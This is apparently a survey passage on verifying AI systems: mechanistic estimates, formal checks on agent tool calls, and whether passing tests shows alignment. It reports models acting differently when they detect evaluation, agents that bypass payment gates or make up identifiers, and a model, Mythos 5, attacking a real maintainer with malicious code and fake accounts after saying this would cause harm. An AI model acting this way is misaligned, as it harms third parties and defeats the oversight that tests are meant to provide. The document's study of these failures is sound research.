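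*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists follow-up studies by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound for the same amount of work. Gross and colleagues had found some evidence of this, as their bounds were tighter for models whose attention scores followed the simple pattern more closely.

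*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies network verifiers to circuits, the subsets of a network's components that carry out a particular task. Researchers usually look for circuits by disabling the other components and testing the remaining ones on sampled inputs. The new method can prove that a circuit works throughout a continuous region of inputs, and for a continuous range of values substituted for the disabled components. It can also prove that the circuit contains nothing superfluous if a condition called monotonicity holds, which means roughly that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. An algorithm can then remove components one at a time until removing any other would break the circuit, at which point no smaller circuit inside it works either.

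A proof of this kind shows that the circuit faithfully explains the network, but the network may still behave harmfully. The method also works only on networks small enough for its verifiers to handle.

### Estimates that presume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has mostly stopped pursuing proofs. Its researchers want to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure, using methods they previously called heuristic arguments and now usually call mechanistic estimates. These methods assume that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise.

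A circuit takes three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs 1 if "$a$ and $b$ are heads" and "$a$ and $c$ are heads" are both true. Each statement has probability $1/4$, so presuming independence gives an estimate of $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$ for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. But the wiring shows that both statements use coin $a$. If $a$ is heads, the statements are independent and each holds with probability $1/2$. Since $a$ is heads with probability $1/2$, the corrected estimate is $1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/8$, which is exact.

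The correction can be very large for rare events. In Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a detector flags an output only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a flag is $10^{-18}$. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. If someone then finds from the weights that the second condition holds half the time when the first does, the estimate rises to $5 \times 10^{-13}$, half a million times higher.

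A sound proof that used only the three separate probabilities could show only that the answer lies between 0 and $10^{-6}$. The heuristic estimate is far more precise, but it can be far too low if nobody has noticed a correlation. ARC's researchers believe that whenever such an estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that someone can find and include in the estimate. This is plausible for most of mathematics and physics, but it remains a conjecture, and overlooked correlations are the main worry for safety.

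The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its prediction for those 100 inputs and leaves the rest at 0 until there is a structural reason to change them. This makes sense for a network that might behave well only when tested, though it looks perverse for an ordinary one.

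ARC judges its estimators against random sampling. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. With a budget of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, the estimator's average squared error should be at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, as it is for sampling. The estimator may use an explanation of the network that is roughly as large as the network itself.

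Neither people nor the estimator needs to be able to check this explanation. ARC hopes to generate it automatically by following the network's training, partly because cryptographers believe that a finished program could be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Formal verification is very different, because a small program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. An outside auditor who receives only the weights and the explanation would have to trust the developer's account of training.

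### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a small transformer's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token. They generated the prompts at random, for example as English or Spanish text. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the work aimed to reduce worst-case behaviour, including by models that deceive their developers.

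Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce a given token, then weights each by how likely it was to arise without the search. Activation extrapolation instead records the model's activations on ordinary prompts and extrapolates to activations that would produce the token. The best version splits each activation vector into two parts and assumes they are independent. Pairing the first part of each vector with the second part of every other then turns a thousand recorded vectors into a million combinations, some of which may produce a token that none of the thousand prompts did.

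Both approaches beat naive sampling. Importance sampling, which has to find the dangerous inputs as red-teaming does, did better than extrapolation, which infers from the model's internals that such inputs exist. On the paper's error measure, where lower is better, the two versions of importance sampling averaged 2.2 and 3.3 for one model and 3.2 for the other. The best extrapolation method scored 3.8 and 4.9, and guessing a constant scored 6.5 and 6.9.

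*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes weaknesses in both importance sampling and extrapolation. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no prompt that produces the token, so its estimate falls to zero. It also requires the exact probability of each prompt, which nobody knows for real users. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because removing the correlations between activations does not make them independent. The paper instead breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine successive thresholds, with one in ten of the remaining cases passing each one.

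### Random networks and trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) clearest success is with untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights when its inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. These networks alternate matrix multiplications with ReLU and have no attention.

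Cumulant propagation carries statistics through the layers, whereas interval bound propagation carries ranges. If a unit's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the method can calculate without sampling that the unit's average output after ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. An interval would run from zero to infinity. Besides means, the method tracks variances, correlations between units and, in versions that need more compute, measures of how far the values depart from a Gaussian distribution.

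For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. With enough compute for $N$ samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. The programs often took longer to run than sampling, though, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

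The method gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC organised a public contest to improve it (Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026), and in the first phase, with 32 layers of 256 units, variations on sampling tended to do best. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that the organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. Those methods did become more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, a contestant ranked about tenth in September 2026, reported a score around 200 times better than pure sampling on networks with 16.8 million parameters, using code written entirely by the language model Claude. 504aldo's method relies on a regularity that the contestant fitted to eight sample networks and could not explain, so some of its accuracy came from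 measurement rather than from understanding the mechanism.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports on a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling and not just match it. The squared error of sampling is proportional to $1/n$ after $n$ samples, so its sum over all $n$ is infinite, like $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$. The conjecture was that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which the corresponding sum is finite. The paper presents such estimators for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the weaker matching principle, and ARC had never needed more than that principle in the worst case.

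Training creates structure that cumulant propagation does not track, and here progress has been slow. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks. Some of them read a list of numbers and find the position of the second largest:

- **10 parameters, two numbers.** ARC's researchers understand this network fully. Two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048, which gives an error rate of $1/(2\pi \times 2048)$, or one in 13,000. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to find this.
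- **32 parameters, three numbers.** They more or less understand it, and their estimate of its accuracy roughly matches sampling for efficiency.
- **432 parameters, ten numbers.** They have not managed to understand it, and would regard an estimate that matched sampling as a major breakthrough.

ARC did not succeed with a model of 432 parameters, although Gross and colleagues had bounds for models with 8,300. The larger models were easier to bound because they use one simple mechanism, and the bounds still missed their true accuracy by almost five percentage points or more. ARC has a much higher standard, since it wants an estimate about as accurate as a sample that took the same computation.

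### The distance to a semantic property

Suppose that a language model reveals private addresses only after a rare phrase. An estimator that followed the path in the weights from recognising the phrase to writing the address could include the leak in its estimate even if no test prompt contained the phrase. ARC would then like to train the model to reduce that estimate. This is the best argument for the approach, and no sampling method offers anything comparable.

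None of the experiments comes close to verifying a semantic alignment property. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, the oracle that judges the model's output is trivial. For a property such as harmfulness, the oracle may itself be a large language model, and a proof or estimate would have to analyse the mechanisms of both models because the result depends on both. ARC's plan takes this approach, with a "catastrophe detector" that GPT-5-level systems could provide, and its researchers acknowledge that a cleverer model might fool the detector. The rare outputs that Wu and Hilton studied were single tokens, whereas a harmful reply can be hundreds of tokens long.

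Another gap is that the distribution of prompts people send to a chatbot has no simple formula, unlike that of uniformly random numbers or Gaussian vectors. ARC's researchers propose to learn this distribution from examples and apply mechanistic analysis only to the model. They argue that training may have shaped the model to look good, whereas nobody has optimised the world's prompts to do so. That is reasonable for prompts from ordinary users, but not for those from attackers. ARC has hardly begun work on modelling the input distribution.

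Size is another obstacle. A frontier model with a trillion parameters is more than 100 million times as large as the models in Gross and colleagues' proofs, and about 30 billion times as large as the biggest trained network that ARC more or less understands. The effective gap is smaller if large models reuse a few mechanisms many times, but nobody has shown that they do so nearly as much as would be needed.

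If the individual neurons of language models turned out to have clear, separate jobs, researchers would know where to look for structure, but the 432-parameter network suggests that this would not be enough. ARC's researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons compute. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. They also built a network by hand on the same principle, which is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. They still could not produce a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, because most of the other neurons are densely connected and the descriptions of the first five are only approximate. Since a label describes only what a neuron mostly does, a proof also needs a limit on how far the neuron departs from its label and an account of how those departures affect later layers. This brings back the compounding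 errors that Gross and colleagues ran into.

ARC's leadership regards the programme as a gamble. In the 2026 post *returning to arc*, its executive director notes that nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve simple maths problems without running it. The post gives a less than even chance that explanations are about as easy to find as the behaviour they explain, and around a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. It adds that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

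## Checking an agent's plans and actions against formal rules

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools, such as a payment system or a file editor. To use a tool, the model writes a call like `pay(to="Ana Ruiz", amount=80)`. The tool's name comes from a fixed list, each argument has a known type, and the surrounding software has a record of every earlier call. The software can therefore check whether the amount is below 100 with one comparison, without a judge or any understanding of the model's weights.

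Tool calls also leave little room for rewording. An email address spelled out in words can get past a string search, but a payment system will reject an account number written that way.

### A rule about payments

Take the rule "no payment before the user confirms". In temporal logic it has the same form as the earlier rule about logging in before reading data:

$$\neg\,\mathit{pay}\;\,\mathsf{W}\;\,\mathit{confirm}.$$

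Suppose a rule bans an agent from making payments until the user confirms, which may never happen. To check a trace, the record of a run, a program reads the events in order. The trace "summary, confirm, pay" passes because the confirmation lifts the ban before the payment. The trace "summary, pay, confirm" fails because the payment happens while the ban is in force, and the late confirmation can't repair it. Software can therefore block the payment when the model requests it.

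The formula has a loophole, because one confirmation allows any number of later payments. A stricter version is

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{pay} \rightarrow \mathit{authorised}),$$

which means that every payment must find the variable "authorised" set to true. The software sets it to true when the user confirms and back to false after each payment. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, a proposal for building ethical rules into AI development, recommend tracking authorisation in a similar way, with an explicit variable that a state machine updates.

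| Trace | First formula | Stricter formula |
|---|---|---|
| summary, confirm, pay | Passes | Passes |
| summary, pay, confirm | Fails | Fails |
| summary, confirm, pay, pay | Passes | Fails |

Because calls have typed arguments, the software can also store the amount and recipient the user saw in the summary. Confirming a payment of 80 euros to Ana Ruiz then doesn't authorise a payment of 800 euros to somebody else.

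The event "confirm" still needs a definition. A button press needs no interpretation, but if the user types "fine, whatever you think", a classifier is needed to determine whether that counts as confirmation, and the rule is then only as reliable as the classifier. Translating the rule from English into logic can also introduce errors, as the Planetarium results showed for planning problems.

### Checking before a run, during it, or in the model itself

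Some developers build an agent as a workflow graph, in which the nodes are steps and the arrows show which step can follow which. A verifier can check this graph before the agent runs. To check the payment rule, it searches the reachable combinations of a step and a value of "authorised" (true or false) for one where the payment step runs without authorisation. A graph with 5,000 nodes has at most 10,000 combinations, so the search is quick.

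AgentProof, one of the systems in Dantas and colleagues' survey, checks graphs of this size in under a second. It found that 27% of 18 workflows had structural defects and 55% failed a human-approval policy. A successful check covers every path through the graph. But most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete graph to check in advance.

Run-time monitoring works for those agents too. A program sits between the model and its tools and checks each call against the rules before letting it through. According to Dantas and colleagues, one such system, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and took only milliseconds per rule.

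Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing the call. A constraint solver rules out tokens that would complete a forbidden call, so the model writes a permitted one instead. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task utility from 66.1% to 70.6%. ProbGuard estimates the risk of a future violation from a Markov chain fitted to earlier runs. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents still completed 80% of their tasks.

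A proof about the model itself would have to show that no prompt can lead it to request an unauthorised payment, even with no gate in place. No existing method can prove this for a large model. Certificates for tool selection, like the one by Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, only estimate how often a model chooses correctly on sampled prompts.

### What the 38 studies support

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026, and a single reviewer selected 38 studies from 71 records. Six of the 38 are surveys or general agent designs that propose no checking method. In September, three of the researchers repeated the search and screened the results to test the selection. They found eleven relevant studies that the review had left out, ten of them old enough to have been included. The survey therefore covers only part of the field.

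They rate run-time monitoring as the most mature approach, and the only one with demonstrated use in production. Their example is LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses and which cut the attack success rate on one benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%. But LlamaFirewall consists of a jailbreak detector, an audit of the model's reasoning and a code scanner, so its success is weak evidence that temporal rules like the one about payments work.

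The survey also concludes that run-time monitoring gives guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. Existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a software engineering task can take hundreds. The payment gate is an exception. It does the same small amount of work for every call and enforces its rule over a run of any length.

A gate can't look ahead. Suppose an agent has to move a customer to a different flight. It cancels the old booking, but then the gate blocks the payment for the new one because the customer has gone offline without confirming. The customer is left without a flight, even though every action the agent took obeyed the rules. To prevent this, a verifier would have to examine whole plans in advance, and the number of states it must consider can grow exponentially with a plan's length.

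Among the studies they reviewed, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is sound, complete and scalable, uses rules that capture the intended meaning, and leaves the agent useful. They did not prove that such an approach is impossible. Using a scale adapted from medicine, they also graded the evidence for nine of the field's main claims. The evidence was "moderate" for two claims and "very low" for the other seven, mostly because each of those seven rested on one or two studies in narrow settings.

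### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with explicit policies, such as verifying the customer's identity before changing anything and getting explicit confirmation before an irreversible transaction. According to the survey, the verifier stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of their tasks correctly without breaking a rule, because they found other unsafe routes.

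The experiment used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 tasks with three runs each. The verifier was the same model as the agent, with a different prompt that contained the policy. If the verifier rejected a call, the agent could try again, but after three rejections in a turn the software let the last attempt through.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
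|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier and, if anything, rose slightly with one, so these results don't show that blocking reduced it. They also don't show that blocking led the agents to complete tasks in other unsafe ways, since GPT-OSS-20B completed about as many retail tasks unsafely without the verifier (21.2%) as with it (20.9%). The clearest drawback was extra computation, as agents with a planning step and a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simple agent.

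The 94.1% interception rate for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If the verifier stopped nearly all unsafe calls, unsafe completions should have fallen sharply, but they didn't. The three-rejection limit can't explain this, because agents reached it in only 28 of 1,980 runs. A more likely explanation is that the verifier missed the main violation. By the paper's count, GPT-OSS-20B made up or misused an identifier in 93.7% of its retail runs, but the discussion of recovery includes only three retail rejections on safety grounds.

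In one run without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to give personal details. The agent looked up a made-up name and postcode, "John Doe" and 12345, and got into an account without identifying the customer. Sah and colleagues suggest a gate that accepts an identifier only if it appeared earlier in the session. A short program could enforce this rule, which would have blocked "John Doe". Dantas and colleagues suggest checking identifiers against an index of valid ones, which would not have worked here if the made-up details matched a real account.

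The study is mainly evidence about small models that check their own work, and it did not test a formal rule. Agent-C's results suggest that a well-designed check can make an agent more useful. Badly chosen rules can raise false alarms, though. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study that replayed recorded agent runs and found that generic temporal rules fired on 29.3% of the harmless ones.

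### Ethical rules with priorities

Ethical requirements can conflict, so Formal Raising gives each property a priority. To compare two possible actions, a program counts the violations at each priority level, starting from the highest. At the first level where the counts differ, it prefers the action with fewer violations, even if that action has more violations at lower levels.

For example, suppose an attacker asks an assistant where somebody is. A truthful answer violates "protection of life", which has priority 100, and a lie violates "truthfulness", which has priority 50. The program ranks the lie higher, even though the truthfulness rule contains no exception. If two actions have the same number of violations at every priority level, the program reports that the rules don't determine which to choose, and a person can decide.

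Developers can also mark a property as hard, so that any action violating it ranks below every action that violates no hard property. Drechsler and Plump illustrate this with a discriminatory action that avoids a minor inconvenience. The discriminatory action would also rank below the alternatives if it saved a life, because a hard property outranks even priority 100. An institution might want that, but the example makes the rule's drawbacks look much smaller than they are.

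These comparisons are ultimately meant to shape a model as it develops. They could supply training examples, select harder cases for training, and filter the model's actions before it executes them. This extends an earlier proposal called model raising, in which a model learns values from the start of training instead of afterwards.

So far, Drechsler and Plump have built a small program in C and worked through several examples, but they have not trained or tested a model. In the examples, people supply the values of variables such as `endanger_human_life`. A real conversation would require an oracle for each property, to determine whether a reply endangers a life or manipulates the user, for example. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge this and consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of arbitrary language models with current techniques. They would attach guarantees to interfaces, tool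 calls and memory operations instead. Training on the program's verdicts might make a model comply more often, but it wouldn't prove that the model always complies.

### Cheaper proofs for the software around a model

A gate is ordinary software, and proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes the work that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem did on 123 libraries. Nobody needs to read all those lines. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small checking program rejects it and the model has to try again.

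The project also had an unusually convenient specification. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. According to EconoTimes, the proofs concern whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Much the same property applies to every library, whether it reads images or compresses files, so people didn't have to define correctness separately for each one.

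For other software, somebody has to write that definition. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company, argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. In one case they discuss, Anthropic's Boris Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events), but they note that finding bugs doesn't prove the remaining code correct.

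If an agent sends two payment calls at once, a race condition in the payment gate might let both read "authorised" as true before either has reset it, so one confirmation would authorise both payments. A proof can rule this out for every possible timing, which tests rarely can. Developers could also prove that the gate never alters an amount and that it blocks payments when its own database is down. These properties are precise and involve a modest amount of code, so making proofs easier to produce helps directly.

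Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a similar division of labour for vehicles and robots. A monitor watches the machine-learning controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when it detects danger. A car on a motorway needs this fallback to slow down safely, whereas a shop's agent can usually just refuse a payment. The paper is a research agenda, and its guarantees would also depend on an accurate model of the environment.

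Making proofs easier to produce does little to help verify a requirement such as "don't manipulate the user". A language model can propose many formal definitions of manipulation and prove theorems about each, but a proof checker can't determine which definition people would accept. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people used to ask how to prove a given property and now ask what they can prove about a system. People can prove things about a particular definition of manipulation, but they still have to judge how well it fits the ordinary meaning.

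### The gate and the model behind it

A proof about the gate covers only calls that pass through it. If an agent can run its own code and read the password for the payment system, it can send money without calling `pay`. The trace would then contain no unauthorised payment, even though the agent had sent money. Developers therefore have to keep the password out of the agent's reach and make the gate the only route to the payment system.

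When a gate blocks every unauthorised payment, the guarantee applies to the whole system rather than to the model alone. A model that never requests an unauthorised payment and one that requests one in every conversation would both satisfy the rule behind the gate, but without it the second would start making those payments at once. The log of blocked calls gives some evidence about which kind of model an operator has, since a thousand blocked payments a day would be a clear warning. An empty log is harder to interpret, because the model may have stopped making such calls only because it learned that the gate blocks them.

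## Whether correct behaviour reveals an aligned model

"Aligned" can mean that a model behaves acceptably, for example by never requesting a payment that the user has not confirmed. It can also mean that the model has the right aims, so that it would behave acceptably even in situations nobody has tested. A model's aims, here, are whatever in its weights determines which outcomes its actions tend to bring about, and a model need not be conscious to have them. The certificates described so far all concern behaviour, but much of the interest in them comes from the hope that good behaviour in tests is a sign of good aims.

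### What a test can identify

Evidence identifies a hypothesis only if no rival predicts the same observations. Suppose an agent follows one of two policies, which are rules that set its action in every situation. Under policy A, it never pays without confirmation. Under policy B, it pays without confirmation if the amount is above 5,000 euros. A tester sends 300 unconfirmed requests for amounts between 10 and 1,000 euros, and the agent refuses them all, as it would under either policy.

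Both policies predict 300 refusals, so a tester who thought A was nine times as likely as B before the test should still think so afterwards. Unlike sampling error, this uncertainty would not shrink with three million more requests in the same range. The test does rule out an agent that pays every time, and a single request for 6,000 euros would distinguish A from B.

How much a test can establish also depends on what the tester already knows about the possible models. Agarwal illustrates the limits of finite testing with a model that takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $x$ is above a hidden threshold $\theta$. The model counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so a tester who tries only those nine inputs can't tell which one is aligned. But a tester who knows that the model has this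 form needs only one query, at $x = 0.05$, where an output of 1 proves that $\theta$ is below 0.05. Agarwal's general bound rules out this shortcut by assuming that the boundary between aligned and misaligned models is fixed only after the tester has chosen the queries.

### Policies that respond to signs of a test

Nobody knows the form of a language model's policy nearly that well. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies what tests can identify when the policy may depend on signs of evaluation, such as a standard system prompt or the format of a well-known benchmark. The main theorem has three assumptions:

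- **Finite tests.** The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
- **Conditional policies.** A policy may depend on a signal that is correlated with whether the interaction is a test.
- **A hidden difference.** At least two of the possible policies behave identically throughout the test and differently elsewhere.

Call the two policies $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Then every possible set of test results $D$ is equally probable under both,

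$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D),$$

and no method that uses only the results can distinguish them. Passing the test places the model in a class of policies that would all have passed, which may include both aligned and misaligned ones.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumption of a hidden difference. The theorem doesn't need conditional policies, since policies A and B already satisfy the other two assumptions. But conditional policies make the problem much worse in practice. A tester who suspects policy B can try larger amounts, but if the agent behaves well whenever it sees signs of a test, more tests with those signs won't reveal the difference.

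Santos-Grueiro simulates this with an agent that crosses a grid containing lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always mark the safe bridge, but in deployment they appear only half the time. One policy avoids lava everywhere. Another avoids it when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful policy failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional one 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. A tester who removed some of the guardrails would have found the problem almost immediately, but would first have had to think of guardrails as a possible cue.

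There is also a limit on how far behaviour can change. Suppose an interaction is equally likely to be a test or real use, let $R$ record which it is, and let $Z$ be everything the model can observe. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $R$. It is zero if tests look exactly like real use and one bit if the model can always tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any given kind of reply can differ between tests and use by at most

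$$\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

This is a demanding standard for rare failures. With only 0.01 bits of information, the limit is still about 14 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a thousand, a tester would have to get $I(Z;R)$ down to $0.001^2/2$, or half a millionth of a bit. It would also be hard to show that this had worked, because even if a classifier trained to distinguish test prompts from real ones fails, the model may have found a cue that the classifier missed.

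### The experiment with Llama

To show that a real language model can have a conditional policy, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to answer every request with the label "refuse" if the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" if it announced deployment. The model never had to write anything harmful. On requests outside its training data, it chose the right label every time, so an evaluator who always included the evaluation notice would have seen only refusals.

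Santos-Grueiro then reworded the notices without changing their meaning. The model's behaviour largely broke down, as these counts show:

| Reworded notice | "Refuse" | "Comply" | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Only 15.9% of the answers were correct. When the model gave a label, it was right 47.8% of the time. Santos-Grueiro attributes this partly to ambiguity about which policy to apply, but the counts suggest a simpler explanation, that the model had learned to react to particular wording rather than to recognise evaluations. It gave the label "refuse" in 959 of 960 cases, whatever the notice meant. An evaluator who varied the notice would have seen that something was wrong.

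The experiment proves that such policies are possible, but it is poor evidence about models trained in the ordinary way. Santos-Grueiro's training examples explicitly required opposite answers to the same request, depending on the notice, whereas ordinary training might produce a similar policy only by accident. Santos-Grueiro argues that because the switch was easy to train, developers can't count on training to favour simpler, consistent policies. This is a fair warning, but the experiment doesn't show how often the switch would appear without explicit training. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good behaviour in tests is usually deceptive.

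### When a few questions are enough

A short test can be conclusive if there are few enough possible aims. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) wanted a test, like a driving test, that would work for any robot. They describe aims with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and call a robot aligned with a person if its behaviour is the best possible under that person's reward function.

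In their main case the reward function is linear:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s).$$

The features $\phi$ are facts about the situation $s$, and the weights $w$ are how much each fact matters. In one example, a robot walks across an island made of coloured squares. Reaching the green goal is worth 50, each white square is worth −1, and each blue (water) square is worth −50. There are three colours, so $k = 3$.

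Suppose the person's weights are $w$ and the robot's are $w'$. At each square $s$, the tester compares an action $a$ that is best for the person with an action $b$ that isn't. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the expected total of each feature if the robot takes action $a$ and then does whatever is best for the person, with later steps counting for less. The robot is certain to be aligned if

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

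in every such comparison, because it then also prefers the person's best actions. The tester can work out the comparisons once, drop the redundant ones and use the rest for every robot. A robot whose weights are all half as large as the person's will pass, since it would take the same routes.

The number of questions depends on what the robot can answer:

| Question to the robot | Number needed | On the island |
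|---|---|---|
| What are your weights? | 1 | 1 |
| What is your reward in this situation? | At most $k$ | 3 |
| How much reward do you expect in the long run from this situation, or from this action? | At most $k(d+1)$ | 6 |

Here $d$ is the largest number of situations that one action can lead to, and the 6 assumes that every move has only one possible result. The numbers would be the same on an island with a million squares. The tester can also ask which of two routes the robot prefers. For the island, Brown and colleagues needed only two such questions. One checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and the other checked that it would rather cross white squares than water.

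They also prove that two test environments can be enough to verify approximate alignment in infinitely many others that have the same situations and rewards. But the tester must be able to design both environments freely and see what the robot would do in every situation in each.

These results don't contradict Santos-Grueiro's theorem, because Brown and colleagues assume that the robot always maximises its reward and that the reward depends only on known features. These assumptions rule out a robot that behaves well only during tests, unless "this is a test" is one of the features. Brown and colleagues also prove that, without such assumptions, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a robot that acts at random might happen to choose well every time.

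These assumptions fail for foundation models. Developers often use rewards in training, but nobody has shown that the resulting model maximises those rewards, or any other fixed function, when people use it. There is also no agreed list of features. Brown and colleagues point out that a neural network can compute the features, so a linear reward is less restrictive than it seems. However, the person and the model still have to use the same features, and a feature such as "manipulates the user" would need an oracle.

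The tests were less accurate with real people, who can't write down their reward functions. In a driving simulator, one six-question test had perfect accuracy when a program stood in for the person. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

The test also assumes that the robot's answers match its behaviour. This is reasonable if the tester can read the reward function from the robot's software. For a language model, a question about its aims is another prompt, and the answer may not reliably predict what it would do during a long task.

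### Answers and actions in the UK replays

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, found a large gap of this kind after an incident in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and in one run it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

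The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the attack could have been an honest mistake. The original record couldn't show whether the model would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore replayed the task from just before the attack, with another program simulating the results of every action. They inserted up to 16 clarifications into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

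Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs out of 25. Five other models also frequently continued even when they answered that an attack would do harm, although for some of them the gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

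Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for instance, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. If the models were honestly confused, some of their mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers suspect that training had favoured reasoning that lets a task continue, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

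The replays can separate hypotheses that the original observations could not, but they are much less conclusive about whether newer models are better aligned.

### Lower attack rates and more suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not try, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

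| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
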